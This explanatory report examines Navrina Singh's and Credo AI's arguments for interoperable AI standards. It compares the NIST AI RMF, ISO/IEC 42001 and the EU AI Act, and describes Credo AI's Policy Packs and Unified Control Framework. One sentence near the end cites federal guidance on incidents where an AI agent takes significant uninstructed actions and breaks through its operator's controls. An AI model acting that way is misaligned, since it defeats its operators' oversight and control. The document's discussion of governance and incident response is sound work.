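# Navrina Singh on AI standards, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and interoperability

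## Singh, Credo AI and the frameworks they work with

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, meaning the policies, checks and records through which an organisation directs its use of AI. She argues that governments and standards bodies should agree on AI standards that work across borders and take account of each system's purpose. In her 2022 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, she wrote that without such standards each company has to devise and justify its own measures of whether a system is fair or transparent.

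Some of the material for such standards already exists. A year later, in her *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (2023) to the US Senate, Singh named the rules and standards that her company helps customers follow. They included the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU AI Act, and the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The NIST framework is voluntary guidance and the EU act is law. ISO's main product in this field, published a few weeks after her statement, is a standard, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets it. Whether Singh's proposal can work depends largely on how much of the work of following one of these also counts towards the others.

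### Singh's career and her company

Singh grew up in India and earned a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to *Navrina Singh wins Wisconsin Alumni Association's 2026 Luminary Award* (Kumar, 2026), she then spent more than a decade in research and development at Qualcomm, which makes wireless chips, before Microsoft recruited her to work on software and cloud computing. *Navrina Singh*, a biography from USC Marshall, the business school where she earned her MBA, describes the same period as nearly two decades of building products. She founded Credo AI in March 2020.

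In April 2022 the US Department of Commerce named Singh among the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, her most prominent public post (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*). The other members came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and from universities, non-profits and the labour movement. The committee advises the President and cannot make rules, but its subjects include standards development and "the compatibility of international regulations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, 2024). Her government role therefore partly overlapped with her company's business. She co-chaired the working group on international collaboration with Victoria Espinel, who heads BSA, a software trade association.

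It is unclear whether she is still a member. An archived government page from January 2025, NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), gives her term as April 2022 to April 2025. Those three years are certain, and the charter allows a second consecutive term. Kumar, writing in August 2026, and USC Marshall both describe her as a current member, but biographies often go on listing posts that have ended, so they are weak evidence of a reappointment. A trade site's report, TechIntelPro's *Navrina Singh Named to TIME100 AI List for 2025* (2025), says she "previously served". NIST supports the committee's work, but its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated in July 2026, lists no members and announces no meetings.

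She also holds several unpaid or advisory positions in the field. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists her in its profile *Navrina Singh* as an expert for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and as a member of the IAPP's AI Governance Center board for 2025–2026.

Credo AI's main product is a software platform. A customer enters the AI systems it uses or plans to use, and the platform returns a set of requirements for each, drawn from laws, standards and the customer's own policies (the company calls these modules Policy Packs). The customer then tests its models and data against the requirements, and the software helps it produce documents such as model cards, which briefly describe what a model does and how well it performs. By September 2026 Credo AI also offered a register of a customer's AI systems and vendors, and a tool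 for finding "shadow AI", the AI that employees use without their employer's approval. The company also sells advice, according to the World Economic Forum's *Navrina Singh*. In her Senate statement, Singh said its customers ranged from Global 2000 companies, the largest listed firms in the world, to small and medium-sized ones. TechIntelPro names Mastercard and Cisco as customers.

Singh therefore has a commercial interest in the policy she recommends. Companies have to work out what each new standard requires of them, and Credo AI charges for help with that. Three days after ISO published its AI standard, Aldana (2023), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, explained the standard on Credo AI's blog, recommended the company's platform as a way to meet it and invited readers to book a demonstration.

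Credo AI's business probably does best when there are many frameworks that overlap enough for one piece of work to serve several, which is close to what Singh asks for. Companies would need less help translating between frameworks if every country adopted identical rules, and Credo AI would have to build each translation from scratch if the rules had nothing in common. This commercial interest doesn't make her argument wrong, and her customers give her a view of compliance work that few legislators have, but she sells to the companies whose views she reports.

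### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it on 26 January 2023. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and is best known for measurement science. It is not a regulator, as Elham Tabassi, then head of its trustworthy AI programme, told Congress in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*. Organisations choose whether to use the framework, and NIST does not certify those that do.

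NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers who is responsible for AI risk, what training staff receive, whether anyone keeps an inventory of AI systems, and how the organisation retires systems it no longer wants.

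The other three functions apply to particular systems. Suppose a bank wants to use a model to score loan applicants. Under Map, the bank writes down what the model is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and estimates the likelihood and size of each effect. NIST expects the bank to know enough by then to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, the bank picks its metrics, tests the model before launch and regularly afterwards, and records any risk that it cannot measure. Under Manage, it allocates money and staff to the risks it has found and plans how to respond to incidents, how to recover and whom to tell. The bank can take the three functions in a different order, and NIST expects it to return to them as the model and its uses change.

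Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, and Govern alone has nineteen subcategories. Nearly all subcategories describe a result and leave the method open. One under Measure, for instance, calls for the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the findings, but sets no metric or pass mark. NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept within the law. Two banks could both follow the framework faithfully and accept quite different error rates. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt in many industries and countries, but a customer or regulator who hears "we follow the NIST AI RMF" learns fairly little about any particular model.

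NIST also sets out what all this work should aim at. A trustworthy AI system, in its account, has seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability come first because NIST regards them as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. The characteristics can conflict. For example, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which may affect how fairly it treats some groups. NIST asks organisations to settle such conflicts openly and give their reasons, but offers no formula for settling them.

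Because the framework is general, NIST supplements it with profiles, which apply it to one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It identifies twelve risks that are particular to generative AI or made worse by it, and suggests more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the framework's four functions, according to Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a technical programme manager's comparison of the NIST, ISO and EU texts. A profile for operators of critical infrastructure was at the concept note stage in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

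NIST is now rewriting the framework. It had promised a review, with formal input from the AI community, by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing the second of these affects the document's structure, because one of the six categories under Govern is about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. In August 2026 NIST's *Executive Summary* page still described the revised version as in progress, and version 1.0 remained the text available for use. Companies that have organised their records around its numbering may have to relabel some of them when the new version appears.

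### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation directs and checks its use of AI.

The standard follows a plan-do-check-act cycle. To plan, the bank from the earlier example would decide which of its activities the management system covers, set a policy, assess the risks and choose measures against them. It would then carry out those measures, check through monitoring and internal audits whether they work, act on the results, and start the cycle again. ISO uses the same cycle and arrangement of clauses in its standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a bank already certified to either can extend its existing committees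 and audit routines to AI instead of building new ones.

Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. Other annexes contain guidance on implementing the controls and list typical sources of AI risk, such as model drift, in which a model gets worse because current conditions no longer match its training data. If a system could seriously affect people or society, the organisation must also assess that impact separately from the risk to itself. A lender, for example, must consider the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan, as well as its own losses from bad loans.

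Certification is optional. An organisation that wants it hires an accredited certification body, an auditing firm whose competence an accreditation authority has checked. The auditors examine whether the management system meets the requirements of the standard and whether staff follow it in practice. Dhiman reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year in between. The yearly audits are meant to reveal whether a firm has let its system lapse, for example by stopping its risk reviews, before the three years are up.

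The certificate covers how the organisation works and does not establish that any one AI system is safe, accurate or fair. In a post for Credo AI, Aldana first describes ISO/IEC 42001 as certifying that AI systems "meet safety and ethical norms", but later correctly says that auditors certify the management system. The difference matters to anyone who buys from a certified company. A certified bank, for example, could still deploy a poor credit model. Its certificate is evidence that it has a procedure for noticing and correcting the problem.

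Unlike the NIST framework, the EU AI Act is binding law throughout the European Union. It sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose. A model for judging people's creditworthiness is high-risk because the act lists that use, whereas the same statistical technique in a tool for sorting holiday photographs would attract few duties or none. The act also assigns different duties to the provider that puts a system on the market, the deployer that uses it, and importers and distributors. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but left their substance largely unchanged.

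### Controls, crosswalks and interoperability

The EU act focuses on the credit model and the companies that supply and use it, the NIST AI RMF focuses on how the bank handles the model's risks over its lifetime, and ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on the bank as an organisation. People who try to connect the three texts rely on a few terms.

A control is a governance action that reduces a risk or meets a requirement. A simple example is keeping an up-to-date inventory of every AI system in use. The NIST AI RMF calls for such an inventory under its Govern function, and a bank would probably need one to run a management system or sort its models into the EU's risk classes.

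A crosswalk is a table showing which parts of one framework correspond to which parts of another. Dhiman, for example, pairs ISO/IEC 42001's clauses on leadership with NIST's Govern function. NIST also publishes crosswalks between the NIST AI RMF and international standards. A row shows that two texts deal with the same subject, but it does not by itself show that a company that has satisfied one has satisfied the other.

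Regulatory interoperability requires that stronger claim. It means that the rules of different jurisdictions are consistent enough for work done for one to count towards another. Suppose the bank prepares a file on its credit model for the EU, with details of the data, the tests and the human oversight. If a supervisor in another country accepts that file in place of a new one, the two sets of rules are interoperable to that extent, even if their wording differs and the bank may still have to meet extra requirements in each country.

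Engineers use the word in another sense. Technical interoperability means that products can exchange data and work together, as when a phone from one manufacturer connects to another company's network because both follow the same radio specification. Tabassi meant this kind when she listed interoperability, along with cybersecurity and usability, among the attributes of a technology that people can trust. Technical and regulatory interoperability can each exist without the other. For example, two AI systems could exchange data perfectly and still fall under incompatible laws. Singh uses "globally interoperable" in the regulatory sense. In both her House testimony and her Senate statement, she applies the phrase to standards and benchmarks, whose purpose, she says, is to take "some of the guesswork out of compliance with AI regulations".

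## What Singh asks of standards, and why

In her House testimony of September 2022, Singh pointed out that many new regulations required AI systems to be "fair" or "transparent", although nobody had agreed on a test for either. She had begun developing a response a year earlier, in a letter to NIST that she signed with three colleagues, and she expanded it in a written statement for a Senate forum in November 2023. The testimony contains the core of the argument, the letter deals more with what goes wrong inside companies, and the Senate statement has the longest list of demands.

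### From undefined terms to enforceable standards

Two banks that must show their credit models are fair might each pick their own measure. Singh told the House that companies in this position are reluctant to publish their results because they can't tell how they compare with competitors or whether outsiders will think the figures good or bad. If every bank keeps its figures private, nobody learns what a normal result looks like.

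Singh asked Congress to require companies to report on how they buy, develop and use AI. Policymakers could then compare the companies' approaches, and the comparisons would yield benchmarks that would lead to "standards that can be enforced".

Singh puts reporting before standards. This order has some merit, since a committee that sets a threshold before seeing any data may pick one that every system passes or that none can meet. But publication alone doesn't make results comparable. If one bank reports approval rates and another reports error rates, a reader can't rank them. Singh seems to have expected repeated rounds of reporting to solve this problem. By 2023 she was asking for standardised disclosures, and she told the Senate to imagine a "report card" for every AI system, covering its performance, robustness, fairness and risks. A common form would help, but somebody has to decide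 what goes on it, and that decision is already part of setting a standard.

The last step, from benchmark to standard, also needs more than data. A bank can use a benchmark drawn from published results to see how it compares with other banks. But if all of them treat some group of applicants badly, a bank can match the benchmark and still be unfair.

Singh's claim that companies hide results they can't compare rests on her experience with customers, and she gave no figures. The claim is plausible, since the first company to publish takes most of the risk. The 2021 letter gives another reason for secrecy, which is to protect intellectual property. Better standards would do little to address that reason, which strengthens the case for making disclosure compulsory.

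### The 2021 letter to NIST

Credo AI (2021) sent the letter on 15 September 2021 in reply to NIST's request for information on its planned framework. Davidson (2021) published the text on the company's website three weeks later as *Credo AI Comments on NIST's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Singh signed the letter with her head of product, Susannah Shattuck, the data scientist Ian Eisenberg, and Alan Davidson, who advised the company on technology policy. They said Credo AI had worked with more than 120 organisations in eighteen months.

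The signatories called translation between technical and non-technical staff the most important challenge facing AI. A compliance officer may know that the law forbids discrimination in lending but not know what to ask of the engineer who builds the model. The engineer may report a false positive rate that the compliance officer can't relate to the law. The signatories thought compliance staff and engineers differed in values as well as vocabulary, and they wanted NIST's standards to bring the two professions together.

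They also wanted audit trails, or records of how a system was developed, from the first idea to live use. These would cover who built the system, where the data came from and which evaluation standards the team had committed to in advance. If a system caused harm, investigators could search its records for the decisions that had contributed. With enough records, regulators could begin to learn which practices are risky.

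Finally, the signatories listed five human factors that they thought a technical framework might neglect. The first five rows below pair these with the closest passages in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the final framework that sets out its functions.

| Request in the 2021 letter | Closest match in the NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Examine the decision to use AI for a task | Document the purpose, setting and business value, then make a first go/no-go decision |
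| Examine human choices in selecting and labelling data | Document data collection and selection, including whether the data are representative |
| Bring business, compliance and technical staff together to choose metrics | Choose metrics for the most significant risks first, and involve people who did not build the system in regular reviews |
| Consider the team's diversity when judging the risk of bias | Let a team with varied backgrounds, disciplines and experience inform decisions |
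| Hold individuals and organisations accountable for their decisions | Document roles, and have executives take responsibility for decisions about risk |
| Keep an audit trail from conception to live use | Document purposes, data, tests and risks under separate headings |
| Translate between policy and technical staff | Make sure the relevant people understand the system's requirements, such as privacy |

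NIST covered all of this to some degree. The match is weakest on accountability and audit trails. NIST asks for clear roles and responsible executives but sets no consequences for bad decisions, and a company could follow every item and still have no continuous record. The overlap is weak evidence that Credo AI influenced the text, because NIST consulted widely and other commenters could easily have made the same points. NIST's current revision may remove the passages on diversity, though it could keep a requirement for varied disciplines and experience.

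The letter's signatories thought governments were right to be wary of regulating too quickly, because general rules tend to be ineffective and specific ones soon go out of date.

### Common standards without a common measure

Singh wants shared standards but insists that no single measure of fairness suits every system. In her testimony, she distinguished parity of outcomes, where a model gives different groups a benefit, such as a loan, at the same rate, from parity of performance, where it works equally well for each group. She would judge a credit model by parity of outcomes and a cancer detection model by parity of performance.

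Singh gave no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented. In both groups, the credit model approves 90% of people who would repay and 10% of those who would not. The scan model finds 90% of tumours in both women and men, and raises no false alarms.

| Case and group | People | Would repay, or have a tumour | Of these, approved or flagged | All approved or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, group A | 100 | 80 | 72 (90%) | 74 (74%) |
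| Loan, group B | 100 | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 (50%) |
| Scan, women | 1,000 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90 (9%) |
| Scan, men | 1,000 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 9 (0.9%) |

Both models have parity of performance but not parity of outcomes. Unequal outcomes are appropriate for the scans because breast cancer is much more common in women. To flag equal numbers of men and women, a hospital would have to flag 81 more men, at least 80 of them healthy, or ignore 81 women with tumours.

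Singh reaches the opposite verdict on the loan model, because it approves group B far less often. The bank could reply that it treats good borrowers in both groups alike. If it raised group B's approvals to 74, it would make 24 more loans, and at most five of those borrowers would repay. But group B's lower repayment rate may itself result from past discrimination, for instance in wages, which is a reason to look at outcomes. Performance is also hard to measure in lending, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

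The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. If a share *p* of a group would repay, and the model approves a fraction *t* of those people and a fraction *f* of the rest, its approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). When *t* and *f* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the approval rates can be equal only if *t* = *f*, which means the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate.

Each use of AI could still have its own common standard. Lenders everywhere could report one measure and hospitals another, which is probably what Singh means by "context-focused" standards. But she also wants assessors to choose from a wide variety of metrics, and regulators to consult the company that builds a system about what performance is acceptable. Giving companies more choice makes their reports harder to compare, and comparison was the purpose of the reports. Someone also has to decide whether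 lenders should give applicants equal outcomes, and how nearly equal. Singh asks for loans to go to different groups "relatively equally" but doesn't say how large a difference is acceptable. That choice is as much political as technical, and countries may make it differently.

### Disclosure, sandboxes and a federal agency

In 2023 Singh asked the Senate for measures that, unlike the NIST AI RMF, companies could not ignore. Companies would have to report what percentage of their investment goes into AI safety and governance, how they have evaluated the risks of their systems, and what they do to govern those systems before and after deployment. She wanted disclosure from companies all along the chain, from the developers of large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to the firms that build products on them. The spending figures would be easy to compare, but companies could easily inflate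 them by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work. The risk evaluations would be more informative than the spending figures, provided that companies carried them out in similar ways.

She also proposed some leniency, through what she called AI assurance sandboxes. Companies would test their transparency and risk mitigation measures in a controlled setting, get direct feedback from regulators, and have a "grace period" to adapt to new rules without immediate penalties. Small firms would probably benefit most, and Singh had told both chambers that such firms can't adopt new standards as easily as large ones. She did not say how long the grace period should last or who would be responsible for harm a system caused during it.

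Her largest request was for an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post with power to regulate AI, including the most general models. She agreed that existing agencies needed more AI staff and money, but wanted a new authority because she doubted that separate agencies could put guardrails in place early enough, especially for generative AI. The new body would also oversee research investment and coordinate national strategy. These duties could conflict with its role as regulator, since an agency that promotes an industry may hesitate to restrain it.

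### Credo AI's criticisms of NIST's guidance

Singh's colleagues, meanwhile, were finding that companies had trouble with the voluntary framework. Fuelle (2023), in *Mastering AI Risks*, a post for Credo AI, described four obstacles:

- Companies were unsure which employees should carry out which parts of the framework.
- Applying such general guidance to a particular use took a lot of interpretation.
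- The work needed people who understood both the industry and responsible AI.
- Programme managers had no sample text to show them what a good answer looked like.

To address the second and third obstacles, Fuelle suggested versions of the framework tailored to particular uses. Credit scoring, for instance, may carry similar risks at many lenders, so they could start from the same list of risks. This is a modest version of what Singh asks for, and more practical than a general definition of fairness.

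A year later NIST published a draft of its Generative AI Profile. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*, welcomed it and asked for changes that would make it easier to use. She wanted NIST to separate the risks of a model from those of its outputs, so that the list of risks would fit the stages of product development. She also asked NIST to label each action as applying to the whole organisation or to a single system, break large actions into achievable steps, and say what evidence would show that a company had completed them.

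Gamboa (2024) reported in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* that some government agencies also struggled to work out when and how to adopt the framework or the profile. If federal agencies find the guidance hard to apply, a lack of staff at small companies is probably not the only problem. However, these posts come from a vendor, and neither Fuelle nor Gamboa says how many organisations had each problem.

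Nearly all of these criticisms ask NIST to be more specific, which would cost the framework some of its flexibility.

### Fewer calls for mandates since 2024

In her comments on the standards plan, Gamboa also asked for "voluntary and anonymized" sharing of information about which standards companies adopt. This is milder than the compulsory public disclosure Singh wanted in 2022, but it isn't a direct reversal, because Singh's request was about how companies' systems behave and NIST has no power to compel either kind of disclosure. Gamboa also proposed a standard for auditing how companies manage AI risk, and common formats for model and data cards.

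The difference is clearer in *America's AI Action Plan* (Singh and Ray, 2025), a response to the White House plan of July 2025. The White House plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (quoted in IAPP, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). Singh and Ray praised it for treating standards as "enablers, not barriers". They still supported systematic testing, rules suited to each sector and international agreement on standards, and wanted privacy, security and transparency terms in federal contracts. They did not repeat the calls for mandatory reporting by private companies or for a new agency. They mentioned the revision of the NIST AI RMF without objecting to it, although in 2021 Singh had signed a letter urging NIST to take account of team diversity.

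One of her requests did make progress. IAPP reports that the plan calls for regulatory sandboxes.

In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that could lead the federal government to override state AI laws. Credo AI's *White House Executive Order Signals an Effort to Advance a National AI* (2025) neither supports nor opposes that step. The company advised readers to prepare for state, federal and international rules together, and offered to help define a national framework. Its 2026 material is aimed at businesses. Credo AI's *The AI Trust Summit 2026* (2026), the page for its October conference, calls governance the only way to trust AI agents and denies that it is a "tax" on them. The company has also adopted AIUC-1, a standard for such agents, which it presents as a path to independent audit.

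Singh was already calling responsible AI a competitive advantage in 2022, so the commercial argument is not new. But her later texts largely drop the demand for binding rules. She may have changed her mind or judged that this administration would not listen. The audiences also differ. In 2022 and 2023 she was addressing legislators who could have created an agency, while the later texts are company posts that end by offering the company's services. None of these posts withdraws her earlier demands.

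Federal guidance still leaves much disclosure to companies. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* set out what developers should do when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks through its operator's controls. All ten practices are voluntary, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

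### The vendor's interest and Singh's reply

Several of these proposals would bring Credo AI business. Its platform helps companies produce the kind of reports that Singh wanted Congress to require. In her Senate statement, Singh offered the company's own AI Trust Reports as one way to provide transparency. According to the 2021 letter to NIST, the market lacked governance tools for mixed teams of technical and non-technical staff, which Credo AI was building. Fuelle ended her list of obstacles by saying that companies need a guide and that Credo AI was "poised to be that guide".

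Singh told critics of regulation that companies want clear rules. She told the House that it was "a false premise" to think regulation would drive American companies abroad or make AI stagnate, because the companies she worked with wanted their systems to be safe, fair and compliant. She argued that companies can get more value from AI the more policymakers help them understand what a trustworthy system requires. This addresses the fear that regulation is bad for business, but not the objection that she profits from regulation, and her evidence comes mostly from organisations that had already sought help with governance. She also cited a 2022 report by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group, in which leaders in responsible AI were nearly three times as likely as other companies to see business benefits from their efforts. Those leaders had chosen to invest, so the finding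 is weak evidence about companies that act only because a law makes them.

Some support comes from outside Singh's customer base. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis of public comments on the 2025 plan, found that a significant number of organisations considered the NIST AI RMF workable and wanted to keep it, or even to make NIST an independent regulator. The demand for guidance therefore looks real, but many companies that welcome a voluntary framework might well oppose the compulsory reports that Singh's argument depends on.

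Not all of Credo AI's proposals would help its sales. If NIST published free templates and versions of its framework for particular uses, as Fuelle suggested, companies would have less reason to pay for Policy Packs. The conflict of interest is greatest over mandatory disclosure, where Singh relies most on what she says her customers told her.

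## How Credo AI turns standards into tasks for companies

Credo AI's Policy Packs are meant to solve the problem Fuelle and Gamboa described of turning a general text into a list of tasks with names and dates attached. The company describes them as "checklists of actionable steps". NIST's framework is deliberately not a checklist, so whoever writes a pack for it makes choices that NIST left open. Customers can copy and edit a pack, but those without the expertise to write their own will probably keep most of Credo AI's choices.

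### From a legal text to a report

Credo AI's *Policy Pack Builder Tutorial* describes a pack as a set of controls, each containing requirements. Each requirement specifies one kind of evidence, such as written text, an uploaded file, a yes-or-no answer, a metric or a statistical test. Some controls need evidence once for each use of AI and others once for each model, so a bank whose lending system combines two models might have to test both for fairness. A pack also includes report templates, according to *Credo AI Responsible AI Governance Platform*, an entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools.

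For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias before using them. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) places this duty under a broad control, "Establish and apply fairness testing and validation framework". Because the law is more specific than the control, the paper adds the task of calculating disparate impact, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool puts forward 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, and the employer can enter that figure as a metric. If the pack's author had set a minimum of 80%, the platform could raise an alert.

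According to Credo AI's *Reviews Documentation*, a manager who wants to use an AI system fills in an intake form. The governance team then gives the system a risk level, chooses controls for its risks, and adds the packs for the laws and standards that apply. Other reviewers can sign off, ask for changes or reject the proposal. The most common result is "Approve with Plan", which lets the project go ahead with the agreed controls. Credo AI's *Governance Plan Documentation* says each control should have an owner and a due date.

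The owner then supplies the evidence, and a reviewer checks it before marking the control "Completed" (Credo AI's *Release Notes*). Credo AI reported that since May 2025, developers using Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry have been able to run tests for problems such as bias and send the results to the platform automatically as evidence. The templates then turn the evidence into a report for non-technical readers, according to Credo AI's *Create Artifacts for Audit*.

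The reviewer usually works for the customer, so "Completed" usually means a colleague was satisfied. Its meaning also depends on what the control required. Credo AI's *Control Library*, an older list, has fifty controls, and about half require the company to document something. One of the others requires the company to define and carry out methods for evaluating a model's performance. A company could complete that control with a poor model unless somebody had set a minimum score.

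### The NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 packs

Credo AI has offered packs for the NIST AI RMF since 2023. Fuelle wrote that they take each use of AI through Map, Measure and Manage, with human reviews at critical stages. Fuelle left out Govern, probably because it concerns the whole organisation and would be the same for every system.

On its sales page for the NIST pack, Credo AI tells customers they can demonstrate compliance and reduce their overall exposure to AI risk. NIST does not certify companies, so compliance here means completing Credo AI's version of the framework. The page has no data on whether customers' risks fell.

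Credo AI released its ISO/IEC 42001 pack on 16 April 2024, four months after the standard was published. Aldana (2024), in *Credo AI Launches the Most Comprehensive Governance Solution to Support ISO 42001*, presented it as preparation for certification, because the rules for certification bodies were still unfinished. A customer could use the pack to find gaps in its practices before an audit. Aldana also pointed out that although certification applies to an organisation, the standard calls for technical documentation, user instructions and impact assessments for each AI system. A company with hundreds of systems could track these in the platform's register.

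In a later, undated post, Credo AI described a core pack of 24 requirements, with extra packs for checking readiness and for treating the risks of individual systems. The company wrote that customers could "immediately meet 45% of the standard's requirements". That is less than half, but the company also wrote in the same post that the platform addresses "a majority" of the requirements and automates "most" of them, and that customers are "already halfway there".

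Credo AI didn't explain what the 45% is a share of. It could be 11 of the 24 requirements in the pack (46%) or 17 of the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A (45%). *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a framework for transport systems, counts 55 items in the whole standard, so the figure could also be 25 of those (45%). The post lists only nine things the platform helps with.

The word "immediately" is harder to defend than the number. Two of the nine items are top management reviews and internal audits, and a bank has met neither requirement on the day it buys the platform. Software can schedule a management review and store the minutes, but the managers still have to hold it, and a certification auditor will check that they did. Credo AI could reasonably claim to supply the forms and workflow for a good part of the standard, which would save a customer some work.

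### From hundreds of entries to 42 controls

In June 2024 Credo AI announced more than 400 new controls for generative AI, which brought its library to nearly 700 risk scenarios and controls. Singh said in the announcement that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Generative AI Profile "demand precise and individualized governance of AI systems". "Demand" was too strong, since the profile was still a draft and both texts are voluntary, but organisations that follow them are expected to examine particular systems. The remark helped Credo AI sell its long list of specific controls, and it also fits Singh's older argument that assessors should judge each system by its purpose.

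Credo AI withdrew its old risk scenarios when it released version 17.0 of its platform. The scenarios came from several sources, overlapped and differed in their level of detail, and the company called the resulting list "unnecessarily-large and difficult-to-use".

In March 2025, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, who all worked for Credo AI, published the Unified Control Framework (UCF), an attempt at a shorter list. They call the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 a solid start but "too high-level for contextual risk management of use cases". They also think such guidance dates quickly and is hard to reconcile with a company's other obligations. They are harsher on ISO/IEC 42001 than Aldana was a year earlier, and they don't address NIST's reasons for staying general. Their main point is fair, though, because neither text specifies which fairness test a bank should run on a credit model.

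The UCF has three parts. The first is a list of 15 types of risk, divided into 50 scenarios that each describe one way an AI system could cause harm. The second is a library of policy requirements, which restate laws and standards in simpler language. The third is a set of controls, each linked to the risks it reduces and the requirements it helps to meet. A bank, for example, would pick out the risks and laws that apply to its credit model and follow the links to a list of controls.

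The authors took most of the risks from three existing collections: MIT's AI Risk Repository, the NIST AI RMF and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to group similar entries, and experts reviewed the groups. The existing collections left out some everyday business problems, such as fitting an AI system into older software, so the authors added an "Operational" risk type.

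Next they drafted at least one control for every risk, more than 100 in total. Many of these overlapped, because good documentation, testing and monitoring help with many risks, so they merged the drafts into 41 controls. Each control is linked to between one and eight scenarios, with an average of 4.1, and each scenario has between three and four controls on average. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, is one of the controls linked to eight scenarios.

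The merged controls are broad, so each one needs what the authors call a configuration, a set of tasks that suits the particular system. For the control on access to AI systems, the default tasks are to write a policy, give each role its own permissions, set up secure logins, record who uses the system, and review all this regularly. Evidence that a company has done these tasks includes the policy, the permission files and the logs. The authors had Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o draft such guidance for every control, then merged the drafts by hand. They don't settle how to choose the right configuration for a particular system. The bank would get useful default tasks but would still have to decide which fairness test suits its credit model, so the authors' criticism of NIST and ISO partly applies to their own framework.

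The 42 controls (the authors later added one) are not all small jobs. As the authors acknowledge, a single control can stand for a whole field, such as security. Butt and colleagues merged 154 obligations from the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act into 12 controls, so the total depends heavily on how broad each control is. Credo AI's own total has since grown. Its 2026 product page, *Enterprise AI Governance Platform*, advertises more than 110 controls, while the page for its free library lists more than 166. New laws may have required more controls than the authors expected, or the company may now divide them more finely.

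### One account of the training data for three sets of rules

Eisenberg and colleagues use training data documentation to show how one control can serve several purposes. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation. They turn this into a policy requirement and link it to Control 009, "Establish AI system documentation framework". A bank that built its own credit model would record which past loans the model was trained on, where the data came from, how staff prepared the data and how the system was designed. Regulators or auditors outside the framework would then judge whether the documentation was good enough.

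The same control reduces several risks, including faulty decisions that nobody can trace back to the data and loan officers trusting the model too much or too little. According to the paper, it also supports documentation requirements in the Colorado AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

| Text | Documentation duty | Control in the UCF |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems draw up technical documentation | 009, documentation framework |
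| Colorado AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems make information and documentation available to deployers and other developers | 009 in the worked example, but 040, documentation sharing, in the appendix |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation keeps technical documentation for each AI system | 009, documentation framework |

The bank could probably reuse its account of the data for all three. But if it supplied the model to other lenders, the Colorado duty would also have required it to give them the documentation. It would then have needed two controls, one for writing the documentation and one for sharing it. The appendix lists only the second for this duty, although the paper's stated aim was to find the smallest set of controls that is enough to comply. The error is easy to correct, but a customer who relied on the appendix could have set up a process for sharing the documentation without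 one for writing it.

The paper also doesn't compare what each text requires the file to contain. Its example shows that one process can serve three sets of rules, but the bank would still have to check the file's contents against each set.

### The Colorado test

Because the authors had derived their controls from risks, they could check the controls against a law. They chose the Colorado AI Act, which has since been repealed, because it covered both developers and deployers and imposed technical and organisational duties. They split the act into requirements and looked for controls that would meet each one.

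The paper reports a match for 13 of 14 requirements, all except deployers' duty to disclose any algorithmic discrimination they discover. The library had procedures for harmful content and privacy breaches but none for other incidents, so the authors added a 42nd control, a general procedure for responding to and reporting incidents.

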